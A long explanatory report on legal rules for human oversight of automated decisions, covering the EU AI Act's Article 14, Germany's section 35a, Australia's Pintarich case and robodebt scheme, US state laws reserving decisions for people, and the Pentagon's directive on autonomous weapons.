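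The power to override is the most useful of these. A high-risk system would probably fail Article 14 if its overseers could only request a new assessment with different inputs, as in Brennan and colleagues' account of Australia's disability scheme. The stop button is familiar from industrial machinery, which is usually safe once halted. But halting a benefits system may leave thousands of people without money, so its "safe state" would presumably have to include some way to keep paying them.

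The clause on automation bias requires much less. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and a slide in a training course might be enough. The clause does not require anyone to show that the awareness changes overseers' behaviour.

All five items are abilities. If an overseer could reverse any output but never did, the system could still comply with Article 14.

### Two people for a face match

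Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

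The two-person check is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring a human decision, but it has a wide exception. The check does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and police and border agencies are the most likely users of the technology. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the logs to record both checks.

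Other articles give suspects some protection that governments cannot waive as disproportionate. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a face may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for a person based solely on the match. Article 5 has the same rule for live identification.

### No duty to decide each case

Outside biometrics, a provider and deployer could both comply with Article 14 even if their system decided thousands of claims a day without anyone looking at them individually. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that checks an application against other databases and decides eligibility itself. The Act would require people to be able to monitor that system's performance, reverse its decisions and stop it. Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid deciding claims this way, since the AI Act leaves data protection law in place.

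The draft European standard on human oversight similarly lists three categories of oversight in the table of contents of its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026): reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Another heading covers cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time.

Overseers may also rely on software. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, Remy Wehrung doubts that many organisations will have employees supervise every decision. He expects AI agents to record what happened and check whether the conditions for oversight were met. Article 14 requires "natural persons" to be able to oversee the system, but it does not specify how much of the monitoring they may delegate to other software. If one AI system makes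 the decisions and a second reports no problems, the human overseer may have little independent knowledge of either system.

Still, there is a reasonable argument for not requiring a person to approve every output. The senior employee at VA's Philadelphia office authorised claims too quickly to catch many of their errors, and someone who carefully examined a few hundred of them might have found more. But sampling is better at finding patterns than individual mistakes, so it would do little for a veteran whose claim was not in the sample.

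### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to assign the oversight described in Article 14 to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. "Support" could be read to include enough time, which a rater with four minutes for each file arguably lacks, but no court has yet decided how much time is enough.

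Deployers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. US agencies have no comparable general duty. But six months is a short time for a person who must first appeal within the agency.

The deployer must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must inform its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and most public authorities must register their use of such systems.

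Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system and how often, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they don't need its approval, so a deployer can identify a serious risk, describe a weak remedy and still use the system until someone intervenes.

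Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

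Article 86 partly fills a gap in the GDPR, whose right to an explanation covers only decisions that are solely automated. A European veteran whose rater had seriously considered a model's recommendation could request an explanation under Article 86, but would probably have no right to one under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Article 86 explanation may be less detailed, though. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a GDPR case, the Court of Justice required an account of how the software had actually used the customer's data, while Article 86 refers only to the AI's "role" and the decision's "main elements". EU and national law can also make exceptions to the Article 86 right.

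### Fines and complaints

A provider that breaks its duties on high-risk systems, or a deployer that breaks Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is whichever is lower. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%. Penalties for ignoring the impact assessment or the right to an explanation depend on national law, because the €15 million fine does not cover those duties. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, as under the GDPR.

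Anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Act gives no right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. A person wrongly refused a benefit would have to rely on the GDPR or national law to recover any money.

For Annex III uses other than biometrics, providers check their own compliance and sign a declaration. No outside body has to test whether a person could effectively oversee the system, so the first outside check may come when an authority investigates a complaint.

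### The delay

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before most of these duties took effect. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will instead come mainly under the EU's machinery law (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*).

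One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and published in the Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. A year later they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality.

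The standard on human oversight was still a draft, open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also unfinished, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The Commission plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already has a guide to Article 14.

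The missing standards are a fair reason to give providers more time, because "effectively overseen" is vague and redesigning a finished product is expensive. But the lack of standards is a weaker reason to delay the deployer's duties, because a benefits office does not need a technical standard to appoint a competent person, give them authority and tell claimants that it uses AI.

The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might never have to comply. For systems used by public authorities, the exemption is temporary. The European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the date by which providers and deployers of these systems must comply, even if the design hasn't changed. An authority that already uses AI to recommend benefit decisions could therefore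 continue for almost four more years before Article 14 applied, provided the system's design did not change significantly.

### What critics say about Article 14

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to bad software because an agency can answer any complaint about an unreliable system by pointing to the person in charge of it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using the algorithm.

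Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its requirements. A high-risk system must also be accurate and robust, and its provider must manage risks and use suitable data, so appointing an overseer does not excuse a bad model. This answers much of Green's point about legitimacy but not the one about evidence, because Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but sets no standard for how often they must catch an error.

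In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act deals with automation bias. The Act makes the provider responsible for overseers' awareness of the bias, but the causes often lie in the deployer's workplace, such as its targets and staffing. It would also be hard to prove that an overseer was biased in a particular case, since people who agree with a machine may just think it is right. They suggest that technical standards should draw on current research and hold both providers and deployers to account. The draft standard partly does this, with headings on testing for automation bias and on overload. If the final version keeps tests of real overseers, the awareness clause could be stronger than it looks.

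Another objection is that Article 14 concentrates on what the overseer can see and do. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs power over the system and enough knowledge of it, but also self-control and the right intentions. The Act deals with power and knowledge reasonably well, but does much less for an overseer who is exhausted or whose manager wants the backlog cleared. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers authority, but does not specifically protect an employee whose employer thinks they use it too often.

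### Military and national security uses

The Act's oversight requirements do not apply to AI developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2 excludes these systems regardless of who operates them, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is also outside the Act. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

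The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same video analysis software to an army and a police force, it must comply with the Act for the police version. If police use a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A defence ministry that used AI to assess former soldiers' disability pensions would probably have to comply as well, because the system's purpose would be to award a benefit.

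The Act does not define "national security." During the negotiations, campaign groups objected that governments could use the label to exempt surveillance of protesters or migrants from the rules. A court could reject an implausible label, but only if someone first found out that the system existed.

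## Which civilian decisions do statutes reserve for people, and which do they open to machines?

Germany lets software issue an official decision without human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Australia and the UK let machines make far more decisions, through clauses that treat a computer's output as an official's own decision. Some US states have reserved particular decisions for people, such as refusing to cover medical treatment because the patient doesn't need it. The AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk systems, but it mostly leaves other laws to determine which decisions a person must make.

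### Germany's line at discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment. An authority has discretion if it may choose what to do once the facts are clear, as when police can either tow an illegally parked car or leave it. It has a margin of appreciation if courts largely accept its judgment on whether the facts meet a legal condition, as they do with many exam grades.

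Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* sets out a clause of the German states' broadcasting treaty that lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically as long as no discretion is involved. Nearly every German household owes the same monthly amount, so a program mainly needs records of who lives where and who has paid.

Discretion matters because of how courts check officials. When the law dictates the result, a court can work out the right answer itself, so it matters little whether a person or a machine made the original decision. When the official had a choice, the court mostly checks whether they weighed the right considerations. A program that gives the same preset answer in every case does not weigh them, and under German law an authority that fails to use its discretion makes a legal error. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports a common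 reading of the section along these lines, in which the legislature wanted to limit full automation to situations that computers could handle easily and courts could fully review.

The line doesn't quite separate what machines can do from what they can't. Some statutes make a result depend on a vague condition such as a "prevailing public interest". Courts review that condition fully, so the official has no discretion, but the condition is hard to program. An agency's internal guidelines, on the other hand, may settle in advance how staff will use their discretion, and a program could follow those quite well. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat this as a borderline case. Language models make the mismatch worse because they can produce a plausible assessment of the public interest, and the section's wording would let a legislature authorise them to do so.

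Tax and social benefits have their own codes with looser rules, which let an office automate a decision if there is "no reason" for an official to handle the individual case. In tax, software flags unusual returns for staff, staff check others at random, and a taxpayer can ask for a person by filling in a field on the form. The general act and the social code also require an authority to consider relevant facts that a person reports but the automated process would miss. A disability claim like the veteran's would probably fall under the social code, so German procedural law might not reserve it for a person, though the GDPR's rules on health data would still apply.

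Scholars generally think that an automated decision made without the authorisation section 35a requires is unlawful but still takes effect unless somebody challenges it, and that a court may disregard the breach if the result would have been the same. A decision that called for discretion is more vulnerable and may be void.

The section also applies only to full automation. Officials may use a model's recommendation in a discretionary case if they make the decision themselves, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn of automation bias. They found that few decisions were fully automated in practice, but that decision-support software was used in many fields.

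### Pressure to loosen the German rule

Bavaria has already dropped both conditions for its own authorities. Its 2022 digital law instead requires them to check their decision-making programs regularly and to offer people offline advice and hearings. In Austria, a ministry draft summarised by the Austrian parliament would also allow fully automated written decisions across administrative procedure. The draft mentions benefits that people already receive without applying, such as family allowance.

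The German federal government wants to revisit section 35a because of the AI Act and advances in AI, according to its 2025 programme for modernising the state, the *Modernisierungsagenda*. By June 2026 the government was preparing a bill to amend the Administrative Procedure Act and hoped to put it to the cabinet before the end of the year, according to its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026).

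Part of that bill, as announced, would make deemed approvals the rule and list the exceptions. A deemed approval takes effect if an authority doesn't answer an application in time, and at present this happens only where a specific law provides for it. It requires no AI, but it resembles the disability rating that takes effect after ten days unless a rater objects. A good argument for deemed approvals is that applicants shouldn't suffer because an office is slow. But as the rule, they would make it normal for a binding decision to exist without anyone having considered the application.

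### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian court has had to consider whether a decision exists if no official has made up their mind. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with both men and then typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano never read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

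Pintarich lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

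Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the idea that a decision requires a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already used software to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the public would regard the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by saying its staff had meant something else. Australia's High Court declined to hear an appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The article complained that the legal niceties were of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

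Under the majority's test, a decision exists only if somebody has thought about the matter. This protected the agency in this case, because nobody had. The test could also hurt someone refused a benefit by software, if the agency replied that there was no decision to appeal against. It might help someone who receives an automated demand for money, because they could argue that no one had decided they owed it. The majority said that their general description of a decision might not suit every legal issue, so a later court could treat a fully automated system differently.

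Kerr's approach seems better for people who rely on official letters, but it removes the legal requirement that a person think about the decision. An agency could then automate a decision without asking Parliament, as long as the output looked official.

### Deeming provisions

Legislatures can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* with a deeming provision. Kerr cited an Australian example from 2011, on the registration of business names. Australia's social security law has a much broader one, which lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision they could make under that law, and treats each output as the department head's own decision. The clause in the disability scheme's 2026 amendments works much the same way.

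Britain has had a similar rule for benefits since the Social Security Act 1998. Section 2 allows the minister's decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The official responsible for the computer doesn't have to look at the claims.

Parliament later did the same for taxes. Some British taxpayers had challenged notices and penalties, arguing that the law required an officer to issue them and that no identifiable officer had. The Finance Act 2020 provided that the tax authority could do many of these things itself, by computer or otherwise, and that this had always been so. The government had a reasonable case, because few people would expect an officer to personally decide whether to send each of several million routine notices. But legislators had required an officer, and they removed that requirement only after the practice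 had changed.

A deeming provision preserves the claimant's right of appeal, but it doesn't make an unlawful decision lawful. The deeming provision in Australia's social security law was in force throughout the robodebt scheme, but it didn't make the scheme lawful because the fault was in the rule the computer applied.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Under robodebt, which began in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight, according to ACS, the professional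 body for the country's technology workers.

Suppose somebody was unemployed for the first half of a year, correctly reported no income while on benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had no job, so the system would treat A$13,000 as unreported income and calculate that they owed money back. The method works for people who earn the same wage all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits usually don't.

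The department had matched data and sometimes averaged incomes before, but staff had investigated the discrepancies. They could contact the employer, ask for payslips and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. They had handled about 20,000 cases a year, roughly as many as the new system could start in a week. When the department removed staff from this work, it also stopped collecting the evidence itself and shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who were told to explain the discrepancy, usually online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old, the system used the average.

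Counts of the people affected vary. ACS reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The counts may differ partly because some people received a notice but never owed a debt calculated by income averaging. The government had collected about A$750 million before it abandoned the scheme.

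The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and, according to material from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

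The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before the scheme started, government lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later rejected averaged debts in individual cases. Appealing those decisions would have risked a binding ruling. The department didn't appeal, and it kept averaging everyone else's income.

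Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that robodebt differed from earlier data matching because it lacked human oversight. That is true of the individual debts, but many officials and ministers knew how the scheme worked. Staff who followed the averaging rule would have produced the same unlawful debts, only more slowly. They might have noticed that the debts made no sense, though, and some staff did object.

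If Germany's section 35a had applied to robodebt, the legislature could have authorised a computer to calculate the debts, because the calculation involves little discretion. But the government would have needed to find or pass a provision allowing the automation. That might have forced it to address its own lawyers' question about whether the averaging needed new legislation.

### Reform since robodebt

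The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*. It wanted agencies to explain their automation in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit these systems. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted every recommendation at least in principle, but it promised only to consider the legal framework and the monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

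The framework's value would depend on which systems it covered. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, defines the term to include programs that recommend a decision, guide an official through the relevant law or find some of the facts. Deeming provisions only need to cover programs that make the decision themselves, so an agency could comply with all of them and still use a model to influence most of its decisions.

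A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Amendments to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies if programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or do something substantially and directly related to making them. This should help people find out that a system exists, but it won't necessarily tell them that the system decided their own case, and it gives them no right to a human decision. Parliament has meanwhile kept authorising programs one scheme at a time, as it did for disability support in August 2026.

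### Decisions that US states keep for people

Health insurers often decide whether treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars them from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history. Software can still assist, but it may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so software can apparently still grant a request, as VA's system does for survivors' claims.

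California already required a qualified professional to make these denials, but a case from elsewhere suggests why its legislators wanted more. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system only sped up payment for routine services. By ProPublica's account, a doctor formally made every decision. SB 1120 specifies what the doctor must consider, so signing a batch of denials unread would violate it, though a regulator would have to detect the violation.

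Arizona tried to address the same weakness with a law that took effect in July 2026. The insurer's medical director must review each denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These requirements come closer to ensuring practical control.

These laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and Medicare has its own rules.

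An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. A therapist may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but needs the client's consent if the software records or transcribes sessions. The AI may not communicate with clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and the therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

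The law's supporters worry that a chatbot may give dangerous advice to someone in crisis and, unlike a therapist, can't lose a licence for it. But many people can't find or afford a therapist, and without a chatbot they may get no help. The law exempts self-help material and peer support, so it may well not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people confide in but nobody markets as therapy.

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, restricted state agencies' use of automated systems in decisions about benefits and individual rights and required meaningful human review. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the emphasis from these limits to disclosure. The state's technology office must keep an inventory of AI systems, and agencies must publish information about software they use in employment decisions. The law also protects state workers from losing their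 positions to AI. New Yorkers may now find it easier to learn which systems their agencies use, but they have a weaker claim to a human decision than they had under the original act.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation that would pre-empt them. He said in the order that this legislation should not pre-empt rules on how state governments use AI, an exception that would protect New York's law but not California's or Illinois's. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the threat to these laws comes from Congress and the courts.

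### Which approach leaves a clearer record?

Germany's approach leaves the clearest record of moves to full automation because each move requires an enacted provision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer list provisions on vehicle registration, broadcasting fees, official travel expenses, batteries and electrical equipment. Anyone can look up when each provision passed and who voted for it.

A statute must be specific to show which decisions legislators agreed to automate. Australia's social security clause covers every decision under that law, so the department can automate one type of payment after another without returning to Parliament. Bavaria's law has the same drawback. When a clause is this broad, the public may be able to find out ten years later only that legislators once approved of automation in general.

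A statute that reserves a decision for a person can lose much of its effect without being repealed. California's legislature would have to repeal a well-known rule in public to let software refuse treatment. But insurers could get much of the same result if their doctors gradually stopped disagreeing with the software. The statute's text would stay the same, and only the insurers' own data would show the change.

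Neither approach records when software starts to recommend decisions, which may matter more for the veteran's claim than when it starts to make them. Germany's government may be moving towards filling that gap for migration. Its 2026 bill on AI in migration offices, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, would add separate sections to the Asylum Act for particular uses, including automated monitoring of asylum procedures. At least some of these uses appear to stop well short of deciding a claim. Legislating for each use is slow, and officials would probably find it unbearable if every department had to do it. New York's inventory is an easier way to record the same steps, but an agency can add an entry without anyone's permission.

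## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to design its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test them realistically. Three senior officials must approve many of the weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before troops use them. The directive does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

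Most laws on automated decisions do not deal with weapons, and the EU AI Act excludes purely military systems. The Pentagon set its own rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy ten years later. The office did so partly because many people in the department wrongly believed that the policy prohibited such weapons. The rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the latest one published, though President Trump ordered another update in June 2026.

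### Who picks the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, however simple or advanced the technology is. Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone that circles over a battlefield and dives at mobile missile launchers. If a soldier watches the video and picks out a launcher, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it finds possible targets, suggests which to hit first and steers itself to the launcher the soldier picked.

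If the drone looks for launchers itself and attacks the ones it recognises, it is an autonomous weapon system, because once activated it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If it is designed so that someone can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one.

The soldier may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let a semi-autonomous weapon attack it. A general class, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text, because it affects how much a weapon can do and still count as semi-autonomous.

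The definition is still hard to apply to targets that move. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether anyone selected the ones it hits.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will find only the chosen target. A missile's category therefore depends partly on how people use it, because the same missile, fired carelessly, could hit something nobody chose.

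### How much judgment is appropriate?

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually.

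Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but can switch it to an automatic mode if too many missiles or aircraft are approaching for a person to track. In his view, the commander who authorised its use and the operator who switched it to automatic have both exercised human judgment.

He applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find an enemy aircraft where communications don't work. Nobody can call it back after launch, but a commander has still authorised force and somebody has fired the missile, much as with today's radar-guided missiles.

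The Phalanx is a good argument for a flexible standard, since no sailor could approve every shot at a salvo of missiles. But the same reasoning could also apply to a commander who sends out a hundred drones to hunt for launchers over several days. The directive does require a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no such limits. The directive sets no maximum time or area, though, so the limits can be very wide.

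### Has a human always been in the loop?

The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz confirms that the omission was intentional. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also distinguishes human judgment over the use of force from having a human in the loop.

Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official described the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This misstates the directive's text, and it is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx, which in automatic mode fires at targets that no operator has picked.

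The official may have meant something weaker. Horowitz says that people confuse the tactical loop, in which someone controls a particular weapon, with the operational loop, in which someone approves the mission and sends the forces. A human has always been in the operational loop, but that is true even of landmines, because a soldier buries them, and few people would find that reassuring. A senator who took the official's statement literally would believe that the directive already guarantees something it deliberately leaves open.

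Nuclear weapons are an exception covered by a separate policy. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass through realistic testing, including tests against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have training and a display that clearly shows what the weapon is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. The military services must also have lawyers review each weapon under the law of war.

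If a weapon uses AI, testers must check that the military can quickly reprogram it. Changes to the weapon after its first operational tests require further testing, as directed by the Pentagon's head of operational testing. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require more tests.

The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. The 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can cover every situation a weapon might face in battle, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

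### Weapons that skip the senior review

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, unless an exemption applies. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act as autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on them against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, as long as the weapons target only equipment;
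- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

These weapons must still meet the ordinary requirements for testing and legal review. The case for exempting defensive systems is that the military has used them for decades and already checks their safety in other reviews.

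The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemptions. Under the old text, a supervised weapon had to be on the ship or base it was defending, where somebody could shut it down by hand. Now the supervisor can be elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) reports that Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", but allowing remote supervision could matter a lot in battle, because if an enemy jams the network, the supervisor may be unable to stop the weapon just when it is most likely to fire.

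The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new, and it isn't limited to defense against fast or numerous attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. His example is a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even if no senior official had reviewed the weapon. The exemption covers only equipment as targets, but that would not protect the crews inside the tanks.

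### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must all approve the weapon in each review. A working group of experts from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review and gathers the information the officials need, but it does not make the decision.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
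| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have confirmed that the weapon, the training and the tactics allow for it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it |
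| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the design and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. Scharre welcomes this addition because the main worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target.

The first review comes fairly late. In a major programme, "formal development" starts at Milestone B, after early research and prototyping. In other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. The Army could therefore build and fly experimental versions of its drone for years before it needed approval under the directive. Reviewers need something concrete to assess, so the timing makes sense for them, but by then the department may have spent a lot of money on the weapon and have officers who want it.

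### One drone through the flow chart

Suppose the Army already uses the version of the drone that relies on a soldier to pick each launcher. A software update would let the drone search a square 20 kilometres across for two hours and attack any launcher it recognised. The directive contains a flow chart for deciding whether the updated version needs senior review.

The Army must submit the updated drone for review. No earlier approval covers it, because the original drone was semi-autonomous and did not need one. The new version is not semi-autonomous, since "any launcher" is a class of targets and not a specific group. It goes out to search for targets, so it does not qualify as a defence for people or for uncrewed vehicles. It also explodes, which rules out the exemption for non-lethal force.

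Before formal development, the three officials might ask how the drone distinguishes a launcher from a fuel truck, and what it does if it finds no target within two hours. If they approve, the Army develops and tests the update, then presents results rather than plans at the second review. If the officials refuse at either stage, the chart's final instruction is not to develop or field the weapon.

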